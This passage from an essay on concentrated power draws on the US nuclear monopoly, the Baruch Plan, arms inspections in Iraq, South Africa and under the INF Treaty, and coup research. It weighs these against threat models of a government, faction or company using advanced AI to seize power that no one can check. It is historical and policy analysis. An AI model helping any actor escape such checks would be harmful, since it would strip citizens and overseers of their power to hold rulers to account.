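The US government kept these numbers secret to protect American power, but the secrecy also left the country's own leaders unsure how much power they had. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, military planners in January 1946 chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would need 196 bombs, including reserves, when the United States had fewer than ten. None of the bases in the plan had the pits needed to load the bombs onto aircraft. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few bombs the country had.

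Several generals and writers nevertheless wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic sites unless Moscow accepted American terms for controlling atomic energy. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with a reputation for pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war.

Truman's government did not do this, and a shortage of weapons is a good part of the reason. The air force had few bombs, struggled to assemble and deliver them, and didn't know where many of the Soviet atomic sites were. The shortage explains less by 1949, when the United States built 123 new bombs, according to Energy Department figures.

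Soviet land power was an obstacle throughout. Even after sending most of its soldiers home, the Red Army had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers in continental Western Europe. American planners expected the Red Army to overrun Europe and hold it for at least a year. Bombing Soviet cities would not have prevented this, and the war could have killed millions.

American forces were small after the Second World War partly because voters wanted their soldiers home. Domestic politics therefore restrained the government both by making another war unpopular and by removing the army it would have needed to win one. A government with robot soldiers would still face public opposition to a war, but it would not lose its army to voters' demands to bring soldiers home.

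It is harder to know how much moral restraint mattered, because officials also had practical reasons to avoid an attack. The clearest evidence comes from August 1945, when Japan had no bomb to retaliate with. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Wellerstein takes this as a sincere wish to spare civilians. Japan announced its surrender five days later, so it is impossible to say how long Truman would have held back.

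Overconfidence probably helped to keep the peace as well, because a government that expects a long monopoly has little reason to start a war to preserve it. Groves, relying on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he convinced Truman that the monopoly would last. Bush and Conant had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from challenging him properly. Zaidi and Dafoe think that good intelligence about the Soviet programme might have made a preventive strike more likely. This fits the race models in which rivals take more risks when they know they are close.

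The American monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could destroy cities, but it could not disarm or occupy the Soviet Union without greater losses than it would accept, and Secretary of State James Byrnes found that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. The years from 1945 to 1949 are therefore good evidence that having sole possession of a powerful weapon is not enough to control the world, but much weaker evidence about how a government would behave if it could dominate everyone.

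### Whether rival bombs brought restraint

The United States is the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, and it did so when no other country had them. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in 2026, says restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and a few other countries acquired the bomb. He says the same logic may apply to AI, with restraint more likely when several groups have it.

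His first point is true, but the second doesn't follow. Both attacks happened within four days, near the end of a war that had already killed tens of millions of people. The American monopoly lasted another four years without a third attack, so something other than Soviet bombs must have restrained the United States at first. The obstacles to bombing the Soviet Union in 1947 would have been just as real if nobody had expected it to build its own bomb.

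Basu's argument still has some force. It is hard to imagine Truman bombing Hiroshima if Japan could have destroyed San Francisco in reply. But a second nuclear power restrains the first only if it can retaliate after being attacked, and the Soviet Union's first test did not give it a reliable way to do that. The arms race that followed also gave the two superpowers more than 10,000 warheads between them by 1959. Having more than one nuclear power may have made deliberate use of the bomb less likely while making any nuclear war far more destructive.

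### Trying to give up the monopoly

Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman in April 1945 that the United States could not expect to remain the only country with the bomb. In March 1946, a group of consultants led in practice by Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a State Department plan for giving up the monopoly altogether.

The consultants thought inspections alone would fail, because a country that owned uranium mines and reactors could divert material to bombs. Under their plan, a United Nations body called the Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or made unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries. If the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants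 on their territory, no single country would have them all, and there would be a balance between states.

The plan relied on denaturing more than the science justified. Other scientists and Groves quickly criticised this, and the method never worked as its supporters hoped.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made three changes to it. His version would return mining and refining to private companies, impose "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" on violators, and end the great powers' UN Security Council veto on atomic energy matters. Baruch opened his speech in June 1946 by offering the world a choice between "the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying all existing ones within three months, while keeping the veto.

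The two sides disagreed most deeply about what should happen first. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and it let the United States keep its bombs and make more until a late stage. The United States could have stopped halfway with its arsenal intact and much better knowledge of its rival. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce, compared the American offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two good cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

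Inspections posed a similar problem. The US air force could not plan a disarming strike partly because it did not know where the Soviet atomic sites were. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed those targets. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country for any purpose. The trade-off between transparency and security was at its worst here because only one side already had the bomb.

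Baruch spent much of his effort on trying to abolish the Security Council veto, the issue that mattered least. If a country broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could respond, by war if necessary, whatever the Security Council decided. Wallace and several other critics said so at the time. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

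In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe believe better diplomacy would not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. They have much less evidence about Soviet decisions than American ones, though Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

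Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. Governments later agreed to nuclear safeguards that left each country in charge of its own reactors. One failed negotiation can't prove that a monopoly is impossible, but the order of steps would be a problem for any agreement that required the leader in AI to give up its lead.

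### The bomb and the presidency

Congress debated who should control atomic energy at home while diplomats argued about international control. The army backed a bill that gave the military a large role. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 increased support for the bill, and Groves may have been the source of the story. Congress eventually chose civilian control and created the Atomic Energy Commission through the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. It also set up a joint committee of its own members and required the Commission to keep that committee informed. Within a year of the war's end, Congress had taken back some of the power that Groves had gained during the war.

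Presidential control over the use of the bomb began in practice with Marshall's note of 10 August 1945, and a 1948 policy paper formally reserved the decision to the president. An American president can still order a nuclear attack without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Two books argue that this changed the American constitution. Garry Wills, in *Bomb Power* (2010), describes the Manhattan Project as the model for a presidency with secret funds, secret programmes and a permanent state of emergency. The hidden $800 million supports part of his case. Edmondson notes in the Statecraft interview that the journalist Tim Weiner considers it the first "black budget", a practice that expanded greatly in the Cold War. Elaine Scarry, in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), argues that Congress must consent to declare an ordinary war and many citizens must consent to fight it, while a president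 with nuclear weapons can kill millions without asking either.

Scarry's argument resembles Forethought's fear about AI soldiers, since both concern rulers who no longer need thousands of people to obey them. But presidents have still lost elections and left office, because the bomb gave them sole control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, not over the whole country. Advanced AI might be able to arrest opposition leaders, censor newspapers and replace striking civil servants, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. The survival of American democracy after 1945 is therefore only limited reassurance about AI.

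Concentrating this power in the president also served to take the decision away from generals such as Groves, who was doing all he could in August 1945 to get the next bomb ready for use. A rule that only the president may order an attack protects the country from a faction in the army but not from the president. Anyone designing controls for military AI would face the same choice. Requiring two independent people to agree would guard against both dangers but would slow the response.

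### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear case is a single sequence of events, and one shock could have changed how it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend studying how people made decisions, not just the outcome. They also list several differences from AI, some of which make it look harder for one group to seize control and others easier.

Governments funded and controlled atomic research in the 1940s, whereas private companies do most AI development. Private development puts the technology in more independent hands, but it also removes a check. Congress could have stopped the Manhattan Project by refusing to fund it, even if it was poorly placed to know when it should. It cannot defund a company that raises its money from investors and customers. A government-funded "Manhattan Project" for AI would restore that power, though the events of 1944 give little reason to expect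 that Congress would use it well.

An AI model is also far easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet scientists had help from spies and from the Smyth Report, an official account of the American project that Groves had wanted published. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and create an industry, and one historian estimates that their programme cost more than the American one. Someone who steals an AI model needs only the computers to run it, so a poorly guarded monopoly on AI might last much less than the four years that the American nuclear monopoly did.

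AI is harder to restrict than atomic energy was because it has everyday uses. In 1946 nobody knew whether atomic energy would be worth much to the economy, and planners could at least hope to separate power stations from weapons. The same AI model can write software for a hospital and hack into a hospital's network. To ban only the dangerous uses, regulators would have to distinguish harmful from harmless work inside the same data centre. Banning the models themselves would deprive many businesses of tools they already depend on.

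Once two nuclear powers can each be sure of retaliating, extra warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being strategically useful. A balance between two AI powers could therefore be less stable than the nuclear one, because the leading power might always hope that its next improvement would let it escape retaliation.

Bombs are also much easier to count than AI capabilities. A bomb is a separate object containing scarce material, and a test leaves traces that other countries can detect. A data centre gives no such sign when its owner starts running a more capable model. Even so, Truman did not know the size of his own arsenal in 1946. The US government did not publish the early totals until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

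## Arms inspection and hidden weapons programmes

The Baruch Plan never showed whether foreign inspectors could find a secret bomb project, because Stalin would not admit them. Later governments let inspectors in, on very different terms. Of the four cases below, three involve secret programmes, and the fourth is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles.

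| Case | What inspectors could see | Who could refuse them | What they missed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme, to 1991 | Declared buildings, twice a year | Iraq, at sites it had not declared | Three methods of enriching uranium and a bomb project | Defeat in war, then forced inspections |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | Nothing | Nobody needed to, as the treaty had no inspectors | The whole programme | Two senior scientists defected |
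| South Africa's nuclear weapons, to 1993 | Three civilian facilities, and later nearly everything | South Africa | The bombs, until the president announced them | Inspectors confirmed that the bombs were gone |
| INF missiles, 1988–2001 | Agreed missile sites and one plant in each country | Either side, anywhere else | Missiles owned by allies, which the treaty left out | 2,692 missiles destroyed |

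Routine inspection did not expose any of the three secret programmes.

### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted "safeguards", the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that a country is not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Iraq had to declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors compared the declaration with what they found. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year but checked not much more than a quarter of the site.

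The IAEA had a legal right to demand "special inspections" elsewhere. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, explains that it did not use this right because a demand could start a diplomatic crisis, and so had practically forfeited it. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who helped to inspect Iraq, South Africa and Libya, adds that the United States knew a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was secretly producing refined uranium ore, but the IAEA did not.

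After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. The first team found bombed buildings with their equipment removed, and signs that records had been burned. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. A second team followed the magnets to a military camp, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for three days and moved the equipment.

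The inspectors arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. In July, facing stronger sanctions, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

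Even these inspectors missed a crash programme that Iraq had started in 1990, shortly after invading Kuwait, to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces an estimate that the programme could have produced enough material for one small bomb by the end of 1991. Iraq revealed it only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons work, defected to Jordan. Safeguards may have discouraged Iraq from touching the declared fuel before the invasion, but they did not stop it from building a separate programme with undeclared material.

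The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which requires a country to give inspectors more information and access to more places. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes that the protocol is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign. The IAEA's practices can also limit what it learns. In Libya, which gave up a secret nuclear programme in 2003, Kelley's team found missile factories with furnaces that could have melted uranium for a bomb. The IAEA soon dropped the factories from its routine inspections because they did not handle nuclear material.

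### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing or making biological weapons but provided no way to check whether they complied. Cross (2021) explains that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept any inspections on its territory. The Soviet government signed the treaty and, at about the same time, began massively expanding its biological weapons programme.

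Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation created in 1973 that looked civilian. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, later defected. In *Biohazard*, he describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and says that nearly every important government institution took part, including the health ministry and the KGB.

Some heads of Biopreparat's laboratories did not know at first that they were working on weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik recruited 400 scientists for a laboratory that was supposed to develop vaccines and protect crops. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he realised that he was part of a weapons programme only once the laboratory was running. Foreign intelligence agencies knew less. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* describes a 1965 CIA study that took the lack of information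 as a possible sign that the Soviet Union had no offensive programme. Pasechnik's defection to Britain in 1989 did more than anything else to convince the British and American governments that it had one.

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, had existed for about sixteen years before an insider exposed it. It employed thousands of people, any of whom might have left and talked, whereas automated AI research would have far fewer witnesses.

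Governments later negotiated a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, report that the United States surprised most of the others in 2001 by rejecting both the draft and the negotiations. It seems to have done so partly because it feared that inspectors would see secret work on defences against biological weapons. The convention still has no inspectors.

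### Checking South Africa's word

South Africa built its nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building them did not break the treaty. IAEA inspectors regularly visited three civilian facilities but found no weapons work because it was happening elsewhere. South Africa secretly dismantled its bombs, then joined the treaty in 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Observers correctly guessed where the uranium had come from. President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993, according to South African History Online.

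South Africa's government invited the IAEA to inspect and granted all its requests for visits. Inspectors could not look into the foreign suppliers who had helped the programme or the military systems that could have delivered the bombs. Kelley investigated the weapons himself in about 30 days of fieldwork, compared with roughly 3,000 person-days of inspections in Iraq between 1991 and 1995. South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons records. Inspectors also had to work out from surviving operating records how much uranium the enrichment plants had produced.

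In August 1994 the IAEA confirmed that South Africa had dismantled six bombs and an unfinished seventh, but it did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was accounted for. The inspections succeeded because the government wanted to be believed, so they offer little evidence about what inspectors could find in a country that was hiding something.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

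Most governments are less welcoming to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when both sides would save money. They argue that a state could remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation, by letting inspectors see everything, but that states refuse because of what else the inspectors would see.

In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond by attacking or by building more weapons. For a deal to work, inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that a state would not gain by cheating. But they must not learn so much that the inspecting state would gain by breaking the deal and using the information against the other.

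A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability *d*, and the inspected state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. Cheating has no expected gain when 20*d* is at least 30(1 − *d*), or when *d* is at least 60%.

Suppose also that the deal is worth 6 to the inspecting state and attacking is worth 2 + *bd*, where *b* measures how much useful military information inspectors pick up as they get better at detecting cheating. The inspecting state keeps the deal as long as *d* is no more than 4/*b*. If *b* is 5, any *d* between 60% and 80% satisfies both states. If *b* is 10, *d* cannot exceed 40%, which is below the 60% minimum, so no inspection system will work.

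Reducing the temptation to cheat can make the deal possible. If the gain from successful cheating falls from 30 to 10, *d* only has to reach about 33%, which is possible even when *b* is 10. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, *b* is zero, and the states can agree however tempting cheating is, because they can add inspections until cheating is certain to fail.

The two requirements came to overlap in the case of the INF Treaty. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either.

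In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed watching just one production plant. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought the inspections would detect enough.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 resident inspectors at a plant in the other country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) reports that the two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* adds that several other countries, including East Germany and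 Czechoslovakia, destroyed similar missiles of their own without these inspections.

The right to inspect ended in 2001. *The Moratorium That Was None* explains that from 2013 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, based partly on tracking test flights. The inspections seem to have worked while they lasted, although nobody can tell how much cheating they deterred, because nobody knows how much the Soviet Union wanted to cheat.

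In Iraq between 1991 and 2003, inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons could also have helped his enemies to kill him. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office protected him, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters.

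Saddam therefore blocked the most intrusive inspections, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. In fact Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

### Testing the theory

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They chose these cases because the three differ widely, and the arms races in them account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. For each, they use government papers, memoirs and earlier histories to find out how tempting officials thought cheating was, what those officials could see without inspectors, and what they feared inspectors would learn.

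Their best evidence comes from comparing negotiations between the same countries. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. They did not agree to limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have shown how poorly prepared its defences were, or what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but later limited similar weapons, once satellites had made it easier to check compliance from a distance.

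These comparisons fit the theory well, but officials who cited security risks may have had other reasons for refusing inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev also became Soviet leader between the two rounds of INF talks. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic political upheaval can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The redesigned inspections may therefore deserve only part of the credit.

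Kelley's account of Iraq also casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's view that there would have been no war in 2003 if Iraq had been able to accept full inspections safely. Kelley says that Iraq cooperated extensively in the last months before the war, that inspectors found no nuclear programme, and that the United States invaded anyway. Coe and Vaynman could reply that this cooperation came too late to reassure anyone. But inspections can prevent a war only if the government receiving the results is willing to believe them.

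The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, has a simpler explanation for why arms control is rare. It says hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical, and that the United States is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to preserve agreements. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state's hostility does not matter because inspectors would catch it cheating and the other side would respond. This holds only if the other side does respond. The United States raised the Russian cruise missile with Moscow more than 30 times and did not leave the INF Treaty until 2019, which lends some support to the think tank's claim that it is reluctant to act.

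### Foreign rivals and a country's own citizens

Arms inspections can serve two different purposes. They can reassure a rival state that a government is not secretly arming against it, or they can protect citizens from their own government or a faction inside it. Exposing secret weapons may not achieve both, because the second purpose also requires inspectors to find out who gives the orders and to tell people in the country who can act on the findings.

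Most arms inspections have checked only whether states were keeping their agreements with each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) names disarmament, stability and advantage as the three main aims of arms control, and all three concern relations between states. The INF inspectors at Votkinsk checked missiles for Washington, but counting the banned missiles would not have revealed a plot by generals to seize power in Moscow with the permitted ones. American and Chinese inspectors checking each other's data centres could likewise confirm that both countries were obeying a limit on AI but miss that a few officials had exclusive access to the best model.

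The subjects that inspectors agreed to ignore show that they were working for foreign governments rather than for the citizens of the countries they inspected. South Africa refused to discuss its foreign suppliers because the answers could have led to prosecutions. Libya let Kelley and a French colleague into about twenty sites but withheld government orders and financial records, largely to protect officials from proof of corruption. The inspectors could still reassure foreign governments without this information, but citizens would have needed it to hold officials responsible.

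The IAEA also restricted its South African inspection reports to a small group of its own staff, lost the day-to-day files in the late 1990s, and shredded some of those files after they were found in 2008. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out that international inspectors verified the end of the nuclear programme but not of the chemical and biological ones. A domestic body, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, heard evidence in 1998 that scientists in those programmes had made poisons for use against opponents of apartheid.

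Foreign inspection can sometimes help a government control its own forces. During the second round of INF talks, Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, so admitting American inspectors would also expose these problems to the Soviet government. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to Russia's biological weapons programme. *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which says that his decree "was, however, not obeyed". Foreign inspectors could have told Yeltsin this, but they would have been much less use to Russian citizens if he had been the one hiding the weapons.

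Technical fixes are also less useful for protecting citizens from their own rulers. The INF sensor worked because it showed the Americans what they needed to know without revealing the secrets that mattered to the Soviet Union. A ruler plotting against the public most wants to hide the very thing the public needs to know, so no sensor can satisfy both. Somebody else must be strong enough to make him accept inspection, as the US Congress partly was when it began to oversee atomic energy in 1946.

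## Evidence from coups and coup prevention

Exposing a plot to seize power does little good unless somebody can stop it. Coups provide most of the statistical evidence on whether rival centres of power stop such plots, because there have been hundreds of attempts and about half have failed.

### Counting coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive. The definition includes attempts in which nobody dies but excludes plots and rumours. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By these rules there were 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

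VOA's *Coups in Africa* (2023) uses a later version of the same data and lists 492 coup attempts up to October 2023, of which 245 succeeded, still almost exactly half. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and say substantial revisions are coming.

The measured success rate of coups depends on how many failures researchers can find. Another dataset, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% if they count as failures. Powell and Thyne leave conspiracies out because the press often misses them and governments invent them to justify repression. Neither dataset can include plots that people quietly gave up because they expected to lose, which are the cases where rival centres of power prevented coups most effectively.

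Holding power for a week also falls far short of capture. Nine months after a 1997 coup in Sierra Leone, a group of West African states restored the elected government. The officers who took over Mauritania in 2005 held elections and banned soldiers from standing in them. The 50% figure measures how often attempts to seize office succeed, and is little evidence of how often the people who make them gain power that no one can challenge.

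### Why officers back the likely winner

The side with more soldiers does not always win a coup. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination problem. Most officers are neither plotters nor devoted defenders of the government. They want to avoid fighting their colleagues and ending up on the losing side, so they back whoever they expect other officers to back.

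A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose an officer loses *L* if he ends up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and values staying loyal to the government at *g*. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he expects to lose (1 − *p*)*L* by joining it and *pL* by opposing it. He joins when the difference is greater than *g*, which simplifies to

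*p* > 1/2 + *g*/(2*L*).

With *L* = 10 and *g* = 2, an officer joins once he is more than 60% sure that the coup will succeed, even though he would rather it failed. If enough officers reason like this, a coup can succeed even though hardly any of them wanted it.

Coup plotters need secrecy before they act because anyone they approach might report them. If each person has a 5% chance of doing so, and the risks are independent, plotters who approach five people have a 77% chance of staying hidden, but those who approach twenty have only a 36% chance. It therefore makes sense to recruit a few people and win over the rest on the day by persuading them that the coup has already succeeded. That requires publicity, which is why plotters so often head for the broadcasting station.

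Senior officers can coordinate a coup more easily because they can meet without arousing suspicion. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes the political scientist Erica De Bruin as observing that plotters who have coordinated well enough in advance may not need to move troops and may be able to just announce that they are in charge.

Plotters who announce that they have seized power still need other people to believe them. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin declared on state television that they had taken power, but the government was fully back in control a day later, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion*. In Turkey in July 2016, plotters made a presenter on the state channel read out their statement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replied by video call on a private channel and urged his supporters into the streets. Independent broadcasters can thus obstruct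 a coup without soldiers, as long as they can reach people while the outcome is still in doubt.

### What rival forces change

Rulers who distrust their army often counterbalance it with presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside its command. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used data on security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010, along with sixteen case studies, and found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced.

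Having several forces might make coups more likely to fail by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, or by giving some soldiers a reason to fight back. In case studies of twelve failed coups and four successful ones, De Bruin found much more evidence for the second explanation. A presidential guard, for example, has a reason to fight back because it can expect new rulers to disband it, since the old ruler might use it to return to power. Differences in military strength did not seem to explain the link between counterbalancing and failed coups, because strength was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success.

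Counterbalancing did not make attempts less frequent. The risk of a coup attempt rose in the year after a new force was created, probably because soldiers resent losing money and status to a rival. A ruler could therefore be in more danger at first, even if attempts succeed less often. In an invented example, the yearly chance of an attempt is 10% and half of attempts succeed, so the ruler's risk of losing power is 5%. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 20%, the risk rises to 6%. It falls to 3% only if the ruler survives until the resentment fades and the chance of an attempt returns to 10%.

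The risk may also depend on the kind of force. When De Bruin divided the data by type, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Ghana's president was overthrown in 1966 despite having created a presidential guard. Because there were so few cases of each type, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that guards and militarised police do not raise the risk.

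De Bruin acknowledges a more basic problem with the statistics, which is that rulers do not create new forces at random. If they create them when they already fear a coup, the danger may explain both the new force and the coup attempt that follows. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) adds that timing is essential to dividing an army successfully. If rulers wait until the army is too weak to object, counterbalancing will look more effective than it is. It may also look less effective than it is, because if rival forces scare off the weakest plotters, the attempts that remain will be the most dangerous ones.

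Gutmann, an economist at the University of Hamburg, calls De Bruin's book the most comprehensive account so far of whether counterbalancing works, though he would have liked a more game-theoretic treatment. Dividing the forces may help only up to a point. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found in 2015 that coup risk was lowest with about two equally strong forces. If they are right, adding a third or fourth rival could make a ruler less safe. This is a reason for caution about assuming that more competing centres of power are always better, although their result concerns armies and is not direct evidence about companies.

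Rival forces can also turn a failed coup into a war. De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, says that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup. Most coup attempts do not lead to civil war, but the risk is higher when there is an armed counterweight. In Sudan, for example, a paramilitary force attacked the army in April 2023, in what Powell and Thyne count as an attempted coup, and the two sides fought for months. Having two forces did prevent a quick seizure of the country, because neither could easily overpower the other, but the fighting did terrible harm.

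### Whom counterbalancing protects

De Bruin's case studies of counterbalancing include Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama, none of whom was a democrat. Coup researchers count the survival of such a ruler as a success, but his country may already be largely under one group's control. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a self-published analysis, notes that Mexico had no coups during its authoritarian period from 1917 to 2000. The absence of coups therefore doesn't show that power is well divided, since one party may hold all of it.

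The same guard can also depose one ruler and protect the next. GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* describes how members of Niger's presidential guard reportedly detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, and their commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took his place. When soldiers tried to overthrow Tiani in August 2026, the guard stayed loyal to him, according to Janes, a defence intelligence company. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* adds that he relied on Russia's Africa Corps to suppress the plotters. The guard was outside the army's control but not independent of Tiani. To protect a country from its ruler, an armed body would have to answer to somebody else, such as a legislature or a court.

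### When the head of government is the usurper

Powell and Thyne removed 52 events from their list because they exclude cases where a leader seizes extra power. This is a serious omission for anyone worried that a president with a national AI project might do the same. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that elected governments have caused most breakdowns of democracy since the Cold War.

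*How Democracies Prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) counts 59 sustained declines in democracy since 1993, 36 of which led to democratic breakdown. Democracies held up better where courts could constrain the executive. This is only a correlation, and some courts may be strong because politicians were already willing to obey them. Four cases in which a president tried to take or keep power illegally show how courts and legislatures can make a difference, and what else they need to do so.

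| Case | Who objected | What military commanders did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | Congress | Backed President Alberto Fujimori | He stayed in power until 2000 |
| Guatemala, 1993 | The Constitutional Court | Went along at first, then enforced the court's ruling | President Jorge Serrano fell within about a week |
| Brazil, 2022 | The heads of the army and air force | Refused to help President Jair Bolsonaro overturn his election defeat, though the navy's commander was willing | He left office, and judges convicted him in 2025 |
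| South Korea, 2024 | The National Assembly, by 190 votes to 0 | Sent troops to the Assembly, but they did not stop the vote | President Yoon Suk Yeol lifted martial law within hours, and the Constitutional Court later removed him |

Legislators objected both in Peru, where the president's takeover succeeded, and in South Korea, where it failed, so an objection was not enough. Peru's army had already committed to the president, whereas the court ruling in Guatemala and the legislature's vote in South Korea came while soldiers were still deciding what to do. Singh's account suggests this timing could be decisive because officers can infer from a clear ruling which side the others are likely to take, even though a court has no troops. Four cases cannot prove this, especially since commanders may have had other reasons for abandoning a president.

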